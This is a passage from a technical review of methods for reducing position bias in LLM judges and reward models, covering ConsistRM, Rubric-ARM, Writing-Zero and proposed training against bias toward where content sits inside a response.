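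| None | 69.7% | 50.0% |
| Human labels | 71.4% | 51.1% |
| ConsistRM | 74.2% | 56.1% |

On RewardBench, accuracy in a single order rose much less, from 78.6% to 80.3%. If average accuracy was about the same as accuracy in that order, the flip rate fell from roughly 18% to 12%. With human labels, it would have stayed near 17%.

Why this works is not obvious, because the objective never swaps the responses. A judge that always picked the first response would earn full reward for repeating its choice. Liang and colleagues credit better training labels. The reward for similar explanations may matter more, since adding it to the label reward raised the JudgeBench result from 52.0% to 56.1%.

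The gain was also smaller for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which went from 54.3% to 56.9% on JudgeBench. A simpler method that uses the majority of the current verdicts as the label reached 56.8%. ConsistRM may reduce position effects in some judges, but nothing in its design suggests it would correct a strong slot preference.

### Random order during reinforcement learning

Rubric-ARM trains two models with reinforcement learning. One writes a list of criteria for a prompt, and the other, the judge, uses the list to compare two responses. Training alternates between the models and rewards each when the final verdict matches the preference label. Rubric-ARM shuffles the order of the responses while training the judge.

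The Rubric-ARM paper credits this shuffling with much of the model's stability, but does not test a version trained without it. Rubric-RM, an earlier judge that also writes criteria but was trained only with supervised fine-tuning, had an average gap of 2.5 points, compared with 1.3 for Rubric-ARM. Most of the difference between Rubric-ARM and RRM-7B must therefore come from something else, such as the written criteria, the training data or the underlying model.

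Rubric-ARM also guarded against position bias when using its judge to train policies. For DPO, it used only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. For online training, it averaged the judge's verdicts over the two orders.

### Balancing how often each slot wins

*Writing-Zero* aimed to train a judge that chose each position half the time. It started with reasoning written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which favoured the first response about 60% of the time, and kept only the pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders. This left 500 pairs, or 1,000 examples, that favoured neither position. The judge fine-tuned on them still preferred the second response until reinforcement learning on both orders evened out its choices.

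Even then, its first-slot rate kept swinging from batch to batch. To dampen the swings, the developers weighted the advantage of each correct verdict by how rarely its slot had won in that batch, and the swings became visibly smaller. For example, if the first slot wins 60 of 100 verdicts, a correct verdict for the first slot counts 0.8 times as much as usual and a correct verdict for the second counts 1.2 times.

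An evaluator can have a first-slot rate near 50% and still flip often, as GPT-5 nano did in the legal cases, because flips towards one slot cancel flips towards the other. The weighting uses only batch totals, so it can't detect these flips either.

*Writing-Zero* does not report a flip rate for its trained judge. The judge's accuracy was 57.5% on one set of writing pairs and 54.8% on another, and an average accuracy of 57.5% is compatible with any flip rate up to 85%. The developers had to stop training early, when a filter for uninformative prompts was discarding more than 95% of the prompts, so a longer run might have produced a better judge.

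### Training on placement inside a response

All of these methods deal with the order of competing answers. None of them trains an evaluator on errors planted at varied depths or on reordered paragraphs, so the results do not show whether training can correct a preference for content in a particular place within a response. Kumar and colleagues came closest with their data augmentation against identity statements, but they varied the content at the start of a response rather than the position of the statement.

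The joint comparison in *J4R* could be adapted. Xu and colleagues define it for any change to the input that leaves its substance the same, though they apply it only to answer order. For content order, the equivalent inputs would be responses such as the three facts about the Moon, with the sentences rearranged. A scalar reward model has no verdicts to compare, but a developer could add a penalty to its training loss,

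$$\lambda\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2,$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two arrangements of the same sentences and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model would still learn from ordinary preference pairs which content is better.

Planted errors would allow a version of J1's stricter reward. The evaluator would compare a sound response with a flawed copy several times, with the same error at a different point in the copy each time. It would earn a reward only if it preferred the sound response every time.

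Choosing the examples would be harder than it is for answer order, because only some sentences can be reordered without harm. If the training data labeled a proof and a shuffled version of its steps as equivalent, the evaluator would learn to overlook broken reasoning, as Sun and colleagues found judges already do. A test would therefore need both rearrangements that should leave the score unchanged and rearrangements that should lower it.
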